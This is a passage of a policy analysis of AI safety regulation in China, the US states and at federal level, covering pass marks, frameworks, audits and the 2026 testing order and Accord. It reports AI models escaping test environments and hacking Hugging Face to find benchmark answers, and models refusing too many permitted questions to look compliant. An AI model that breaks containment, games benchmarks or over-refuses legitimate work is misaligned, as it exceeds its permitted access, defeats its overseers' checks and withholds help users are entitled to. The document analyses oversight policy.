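The company then draws 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse, such as requests for terrorist propaganda. The chatbot refuses 288, or 96%, and passes. Finally, the company draws 300 questions that the chatbot should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, customs and health. The chatbot refuses 18 of these, or 6%, which is over the limit of 15.

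The standard requires every result to be satisfactory, so the model fails the whole output test for refusing too many questions. Without the limit on refusals, a chatbot that declined to answer anything would get a perfect score.

The company retrains the model to answer more readily. The model now refuses 286 of the questions it should refuse and 12 of those it should answer, so it passes both tests.

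The company might also have passed by luck. If the original chatbot refuses 30 of the 500 questions in the bank (also 6%), a random draw of 300 will include 15 or fewer of those 30 about one time in six. The standard does not forbid a developer from drawing again after failing.

### Who writes and marks the questions

The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not require the final assessment to use different questions from those used in training. A developer could therefore train its chatbot to give good answers to the 2,000 questions in its bank and then test it on a sample of 1,000 of them. The result would show little about how the chatbot handles questions it has not seen.

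Developers must update the question bank at least once a month, but they write the new questions themselves. A regulator could largely solve this problem by testing with its own secret questions. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* lists outside testing as part of the Chinese system, though the standard does not specify how any official test should be designed.

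The score also depends on who marks the answers. People will usually agree on whether an answer discloses someone's home address, but may not agree on whether it harms the national image, which is partly a political judgement. If a stricter reviewer had rejected another 40 of the student chatbot's answers, its score would have fallen from 93% to 89%, and it would have failed.

### Political content

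The most common objection from abroad is that the standard enforces censorship. The Georgetown University team that translated the 2024 version noted that copyright and privacy risks are widely recognised internationally, whereas the standard's rules on questions about China's political system and history are specific to a tightly censored internet. The questions a chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, beliefs and national heroes, so it can't comply by declining to discuss politics. It has to answer them without saying anything on the prohibited list.

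The eight "core values" risks and the nine kinds of discrimination make up 17 of the 31. That count somewhat overstates the political content, since European and American rules also address discrimination, and most governments would object to chatbots promoting terrorism. But the 17 risks get extra weight in the question bank, where a developer must write at least 50 questions for each of them and at least 20 for each of the other 14. If a developer wrote only 20 for each of those 14, a chatbot could give bad answers to every question on nine of them and still score about 91%, as long as it answered the rest well.

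The emphasis continues after launch. Emergency guidelines that TC260 published in September 2025 put a serious violation of core values in the same broad class of incident as a large data leak.

Political rules can also make a model less useful. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested models on 2,303 questions and found that they achieved high compliance by refusing ambiguous or borderline ones. The standard limits refusals to 5% of the questions a model should answer, but this may not prevent the problem, because developers choose those questions and have little reason to include difficult ones.

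### What a 90% pass mark can measure

Defenders can fairly reply that the Chinese standard is one of the few AI rules anywhere with a numerical pass mark. It sets requirements that the EU code leaves to developers, such as the minimum sample and the score below which a model fails. Companies that follow it will produce results in the same form, and an official can ask any of them for its 1,000 questions and answers. The standard also shows that a government can set a pass mark for a general-purpose model without a complete theory of AI safety, by choosing one kind of failure and counting it.

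The method suits offensive or illegal content because reviewers can see the failure in the answer, and because one bad answer usually does limited damage. It is much less suitable for severe risks, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, where one bad answer might be enough to cause serious harm. If a model gives a bad answer to one risky question in ten, and the answers are independent, a user who asks 22 such questions has a 90% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Filters would reduce that chance, but the standard sets no pass rate for the model and its filters together.

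The test also measures what a model writes in response to ordinary prompts, and a developer can pass by training it to refuse. Somebody who downloads the model's weights may be able to remove that training. The test would not show how much the model then knows about weapons, which the trials comparing novices with and without a model are meant to measure.

### Severe risks and AI agents

The 2024 version told developers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological or chemical weapons, but gave no test for any of these. The 2025 version dropped the passage. Its list of 31 risks does not name weapons or loss of control, although reviewers could probably count instructions for a weapon as content that other laws prohibit.

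China discusses those dangers mainly in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance with no pass marks. The first version, in September 2024, already covered the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, while the Communist Party's focus on information content remained unchanged.

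TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development may outrun human control. It adds principles for grading risks and a framework for managing agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* describes five risk levels and controls for agents, including a unique identity, only the permissions they need, and human approval for high-risk actions. It also points out that the document counts supply cut-offs caused by foreign export controls as an AI safety risk, which no American list would include.

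The framework may matter more than its voluntary status suggests. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says regulators can use the framework as a ruler to measure companies. TC260 has also based standards on earlier versions, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

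Agents are likely to be the first area where this guidance becomes binding. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that a government policy issued in May 2026 names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The same month the government published seven standards on how agents identify themselves and work together, which iXBT's *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (2026) describes as recommendations. The risk also applies to Chinese models. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

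In July the standards agency approved work on a mandatory standard for AI agents that serve the public. Yi (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, reports that the drafters, led by China Mobile and two state technical bodies, intend to turn broad red lines into requirements inspectors can test. Yi also reports that the standard will provide a legal basis for controlling market access.

Agents may suit a numerical pass mark better than chatbots, because reviewers can check the logs to see whether an agent made a payment without permission. But sample size would matter far more. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 test tasks without an unauthorised payment would show only that the true rate is below about three in 1,000. If a million people each gave such an agent one task a day, that rate could mean up to 3,000 unauthorised payments a day.

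## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

American developers do not have to meet a pass mark, as Chinese developers do, and since January 2025 they have had no general federal duty to report on their models. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but three states have. California acted in 2025, New York finalized its law in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let each developer decide how strict its framework is. California's governor had vetoed an earlier, tougher bill.

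### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100m, and versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) at a cost of more than $10m. The bill barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

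That rule was about results, though it was loosely worded. Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they still controlled. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill summary on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, also lists an annual independent audit from 2026. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system.

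Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against it, as Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Anthropic narrowly supported the bill after amendments, but still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

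Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and a law that overlooked them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks.

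Newsom was right that size is a crude measure. A modest model trained on virus genomes could help a weapon-maker more than a much larger chatbot, which is presumably why Biden's order had set a lower threshold for biological models. But that is a reason to cover more models, which few of the bill's opponents were asking for. Newsom's complaint that the bill regulated even basic functions is weaker. A model that drafts one user's shopping list might be asked by another user for help with a weapon, and the bill dealt only with dangers like the weapon.

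Supporters of the bill also thought Newsom had exaggerated the burden. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill mostly required a company to have a policy, publish it and follow it. His summary fits most of the bill's duties but omits its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

### The expert report

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should act before a catastrophe happened, and that a California-only approach might be justified. Along with the veto, he announced a study by several academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill.

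In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning. AI companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state should let them design their own safety practices but require them to disclose the evidence, which government bodies should then check. The disclosures would also help with the evidence dilemma, because lawmakers would learn more about the risks before deciding whether to write stricter rules.

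This changed what California legislators were debating. Enforcing SB 1047 would have required a court to decide whether a model was too risky to release, whereas enforcing a disclosure law only requires checking whether a company has published what it should.

The report also called independent risk assessment essential, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, which interprets the report as recommending third-party audits. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did not include audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

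### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that also had more than $500m in revenue in the previous year.

Newsom accepted a law that relies on size even more heavily than the one he vetoed. This is defensible because a crude threshold does less harm when the duties are light. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

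The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

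- publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and its own internal use of models;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
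- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on the response.

Companies may not retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower law. If a covered employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

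The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1m for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500m threshold and 0.005% for one with $20bn. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties, such as reporting incidents, but the law sets no fine for breaching them.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a weak one. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is still an improvement on voluntary practice, where Stelling and colleagues found companies that had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. SB 53 makes this unlawful for large developers.

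### The first year in California

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. If courts accepted such a defence, companies would benefit from writing vague frameworks.

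The bigger test came in July with the Hugging Face hack. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in the link between their test environment and the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the benchmark they were taking. The intrusion lasted several days and involved thousands of actions before Hugging Face noticed.

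OpenAI disclosed the hack, but SB 53 did not make it do so. A state emergency official told Mission Local that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The law recognises four kinds of critical incident:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or more than $1bn of damage;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
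- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The breach at Hugging Face killed nobody and caused far less than $1bn in damage, so only the rule on deception might have applied. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the state reporting laws arguably did not cover the breach, and that a compulsory report would have contained very little anyway. SB 53 requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was linked to the company's internal use of the model.

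Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It would have been more likely to cover the hack, because its reportable incidents included a model acting on its own initiative if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, and wants stronger protection against models getting around internal controls.

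These changes are sensible, but they would not make near misses reportable unless legislators also changed the definition of an incident. SB 53's reporting requirement mostly covers incidents in which someone has been hurt, whereas aviation's reporting system also collects near misses.

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. In November, Singer and colleagues still considered basic questions unsettled, including how detailed a framework has to be. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is due in January 2027.

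### New York's rewritten law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. Legislators removed audit requirements and whistleblower protection from early drafts, but the version they passed in 2025 still barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule much like the one in SB 1047.

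Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the whole article with a close copy of California's law and dropped the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalty fell from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones.

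Hochul had a point about "unreasonable risk", since a developer could not know in advance which risks a court would consider unreasonable. But the amendment removed the standard instead of making it more specific, and left each company to set its own.

New York added some provisions that California lacks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system at the large developers' expense. The office can also require further disclosures by rule, so New York could become stricter without another vote in the legislature.

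| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

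### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law copies California's definitions and most of its duties, and is the first American law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines a company's "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviation, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The law does not require the auditor to test a model or to judge whether the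 framework would prevent a catastrophe. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which is broader than what the Act requires.

The auditor has some independence. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must see unredacted versions of the company's published documents. But the company chooses and pays the auditor. It publishes the report with redactions, and the state receives the redacted copy. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted report on request.

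Suppose a developer writes a weak framework that requires extra safeguards against biological misuse only if a model at least triples novices' success rate on a set of laboratory planning tasks. The developer promises to test this on 40 novices and to use outside evaluators "where appropriate". In the test, 4 of the 20 novices with only the internet succeed, compared with 10 of the 20 who also have the model. The success rate is only 2.5 times as high with the model, so the developer releases the model without extra safeguards.

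| What the law requires | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Set the threshold at three times the novices' normal success rate | Complies |
| Describe its use of outside evaluators | Promised them "where appropriate", then used none | Complies |
| Follow the framework | Ran the test on 40 people and compared the result with the threshold | Complies |
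| Publish summaries of its assessments | Reported the result and the absence of outside evaluators | Complies |

The company gets a clean audit. But the test included so few people that a measured ratio of 2.5 is consistent with a true ratio as high as 6.7, at 95% confidence. Another company might have required safeguards at a ratio of 1.5.

Suppose this stricter company promised to test 400 novices before each release, but recruits only 300, measures a ratio of 1.2 and releases its model. Its test was far better and its model looks safer, but it broke its own framework. Because the auditor may report a material deviation and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1m, the law gives companies a reason to promise less.

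Publication partly limits this problem. Anyone can read that the weak company set its threshold at three, and journalists, customers or the EU's AI Office can ask why. The company might also break the rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk if it told the public that its test had ruled out a serious danger. But both checks depend on an outsider noticing the weak threshold, because finding it is not part of the auditor's job.

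### The companies and the audit clause

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed its audit clause. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and raised concerns about SB 53. Anthropic was an early supporter of SB 53, though Shen and Lim note in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that the company would have preferred a consistent federal approach.

The two companies' support is easier to understand given that the auditor checks them against frameworks they wrote themselves and already publish. Such an audit is less threatening than a court's view of "unreasonable risk". California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice. The three laws mainly make that practice compulsory and set penalties for violations.

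There is also a practical objection to the audit clause, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" when hardly any exist for frontier AI. Financial auditors have detailed rules on how to record a sale or value a building, but two AI auditors could reasonably disagree about what using outside evaluators "where appropriate" means. The requirement starts in 2028, which gives the profession eighteen months from signature to agree on methods. The first reports may vary in quality, but this does not seem a good reason to have no audits, since auditors are unlikely to develop methods for work that nobody has to buy.

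### Whether the three laws form a national standard

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount in practice to a national compliance standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging "patchwork" of state rules.

For large developers, the claim that these laws amount to a national standard is mostly right. The laws use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, the same $500m revenue test and nearly identical lists of topics the framework must cover. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a company that sells a chatbot nationwide can't easily avoid it. The simplest way to comply everywhere is to write one framework, report incidents within 72 hours and hire the auditor that Illinois requires.

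The Illinois audit will also have effects in California and New York, because the audit report is public and a company that breaks its own framework violates the law in all three states. If the auditor finds that a company skipped a promised test, the attorneys general of the other two states can read the finding, and a first offence could cost the company up to $3m in total.

But the laws set a national standard for disclosure and include little about how safe a model must be. Americans for Responsible Innovation made this argument against copying SB 53 into federal law, and quoted Newsom's own view that it "does a little, not enough". In February 2026, Wiener thought SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), but that was before the Hugging Face hack.

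The states also wrote their laws to allow for federal replacements. California and New York can let companies follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's rules. Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its law only if they also require independent audits. Congress could override that condition, and some of the bills before it would displace state laws on frontier AI entirely.

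## The US pre-release testing framework and the White House Accord of 2026

The three state laws leave testing to the developers and their contractors. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up their own process for testing some frontier models before release, if the developer agrees. In September six companies promised him they would have their safety controls audited.

Federal officials became more interested in testing after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026. Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, so they could repair their systems before hackers had similar tools. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House then stopped Anthropic from adding more partners. OpenAI had a model that was almost as capable, but its partner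 programme got less scrutiny. In effect, officials were licensing one company's model without any published rule.

### The draft that failed in May

Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would replace this improvisation with a procedure. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government access to a model up to 90 days before release. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

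The main objector was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. He called the president that morning, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Kahn cites reports that Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. His fear had some basis, since another Trump adviser, Kevin Hassett, had suggested a week earlier that the government would review models as the FDA reviews drugs. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft.

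The leaked draft already tried to meet Sacks's objection with a clause, quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, stating that nothing in the text authorises mandatory licensing. They accept that a 90-day wait is a real drawback, and that officials who help choose which companies get early access can favour some over others. But they think an order is worth these drawbacks, because without one the government would still get access to models, through back channels and on terms that change from case to case.

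Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the wait had shrunk to 30 days and that NIST had gained a role in the testing. It also presents the ban on licensing as new, but the leaked draft had the same clause. The objectors therefore won a shorter delay but no protection against a future president, who could replace the order as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's.

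### How the order works

The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
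2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which might include banks, hospitals and power companies that need to repair their systems before attackers can use the model.

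Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, although Defense One and others describe them as running up to its public release. If a developer plans to give its model to banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government can have it from 1 September.

The order uses a capability threshold, whereas the state laws use a computation threshold. This addresses Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked small, specialised models, because such a model would be covered if it were good at hacking. But the benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it performed poorly at hacking. Developers also can't tell from their own records whether a model is covered, as they can with a computation threshold, and the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

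The EU's code of practice requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a dangerous tier, but the order requires none for a model that crosses its threshold. The developer may show the model to the government, and the order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming. The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers might decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Sensitive details about many models would also be stored in federal computer systems, which would make those systems a target.

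The word "voluntary" also needs some qualification. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Having seen this, Anthropic's rivals may not feel entirely free to refuse.

Giving the decision to the NSA settled a dispute between the Commerce Department, which wanted its AI testing centre to stay in charge, and the intelligence agencies, which wanted the job. One argument for the agencies, given by Kahn, is that the centre's experts do not necessarily have the classified information or advanced cyber expertise the work requires. The centre, however, could publish its findings. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials told the centre to stop releasing assessments of models while they carried out the order.

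### The confidential framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, the detailed terms on which developers would hand over their models. The White House met the deadline but refused to publish the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the final version with a larger group that also included Meta and Nvidia.

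Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on the White House meetings, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either phrase. Reviewers would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems.

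The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This gap is odd because testing before release matters most for models that no one can withdraw afterwards. The exclusion does less harm while open models lag behind the best closed ones. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering whether to include open models.

Companies do not have to reveal whether they took part, and nobody has to publish the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in September that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". Astra's results were not made public.

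### Whether a standard can be secret

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that the process lets officials deny or restrict the public's access to a model, and that outsiders cannot check how they use this power. It adds that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them, and that Congress needs to read it before writing laws on the same subject. The signatories accept that the government may have to withhold some parts.

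Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were also unhappy. Their complaint concerned the purpose of a baseline, which is to let companies know in advance what they need to do. A company outside the August meetings could not learn what the government would look for until it had approached the government.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but acknowledges that a published benchmark would help foreign governments work out which attacks American agencies can detect. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which is a weakness of the Chinese test. Semafor's *View* adds that the programme is mainly useful for giving the government early notice of new offensive abilities, knowledge that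 any government would want to keep private. It also suggests that officials may be hiding very little, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

These are good reasons to hide the questions and the scores, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not to hide how the programme works. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who does not generally favour regulation, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but that he saw none for concealing the process.

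The government's explanation for not publishing the framework has shifted. In early August a White House official told Axios, in effect, that officials did not have to publicise a document just because it was unclassified. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group also wanted to know what legal authority the government was relying on, since Congress had passed no law on the subject.

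On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld documents. The government argued that disclosing the seven-page framework could cause "grave damage to national security". It withheld another 46 pages of messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access, partly because the messages draw on confidential customer lists. Confidentiality is a reasonable ground for protecting the names, but it is much harder to believe that all seven pages of the framework are too dangerous to publish, including any passages on deadlines and confidentiality. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

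### The Accord of 29 September

The June order concerned the damage that people might do with a model. Incidents that summer showed that models could also do damage on their own during tests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta reported an incident of its own.

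On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Musk signed for xAI, which had never publicly joined the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft joined those commitments but are not on the list.

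The signatories agreed to put four layers of checks around their models. The arrangement closely resembles the way a large company controls its money:

| Layer | A hotel chain's accounts | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Two managers must approve every large payment | The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack other systems |
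| Internal checking team | Internal auditors look at a sample of payments for both approvals | A team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor | An accounting firm gives an opinion on the accounts | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work |
| Board committee | Independent directors oversee the auditors and receive their reports | Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company acts on them |

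Putting four layers in sequence makes sense because each can catch a failure in the one before. A manager who approves false invoices may fool a colleague but not the internal auditor, and an auditor under pressure from the chief executive can go to the board. AI companies have the same need, because an engineer who notices that a test environment can reach the internet may also be the person whose project would stop if the connection were closed.

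The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, which Reuters reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SpaceX now appears on the list in place of xAI.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
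| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. If the auditors help write those standards, they will later be checking their own work, which US law largely prohibits auditors of listed companies from doing.

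### What the accountants have that the Accord lacks

Auditors under the Accord will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company itself decides what the controls are intended to do. In a financial audit, by contrast, an accounting firm compares a company's accounts with published rules that every listed company must follow. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not specify a single method of testing or set up a common auditor appointed by the government. The companies have promised to meet regularly to write standards, which may lead to a common test, but the companies that have to pass the test would also write it.

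The Accord also sets no pass mark, and accounting practice would be a poor guide to choosing one. By the 3/n rule, an auditor who checks 60 payments and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all payments are wrong. This may be good enough for invoices, because most mistakes are small and the company can recover the money. But suppose a developer's models try to leave their test environment 1,000 times a year. A barrier that fails 5% of the time would let them out about 50 times. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the auditor would need 3,000 attempts without a failure, yet a signatory could satisfy the Accord with a sample of either 60 or 3,000.

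The Accord also names no one to enforce it and sets no penalties, so if an AI company misses the deadline for hiring its auditor, the White House can only object. The history of accounting suggests that enforcement matters more than the number of layers of oversight. Enron, an energy company, had an outside auditor and an audit committee when it collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which strengthened those layers but also created a board to inspect and fine accounting firms. Under the act, executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

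Investors can also read the accounting firm's opinion on the hotel chain because the chain must publish it. Auditors under the Accord report to the board committee, and the Accord does not provide for giving the public or the government a copy. Illinois will require publication, but only from 2028 and with redactions.

Some of the Accord could become enforceable indirectly through California's SB 53. If a signatory subject to that law writes the four layers into its published safety framework, skipping one would break the law, with a penalty of up to $1m. The company can avoid this liability by leaving the layers out of its framework.

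### Self-policing and its critics

Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The administration's main reason, given in his June order, is that burdensome regulation would stifle the innovation that keeps America ahead. Zuckerberg said the commitment to controls and audits should give people more confidence in the technology. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

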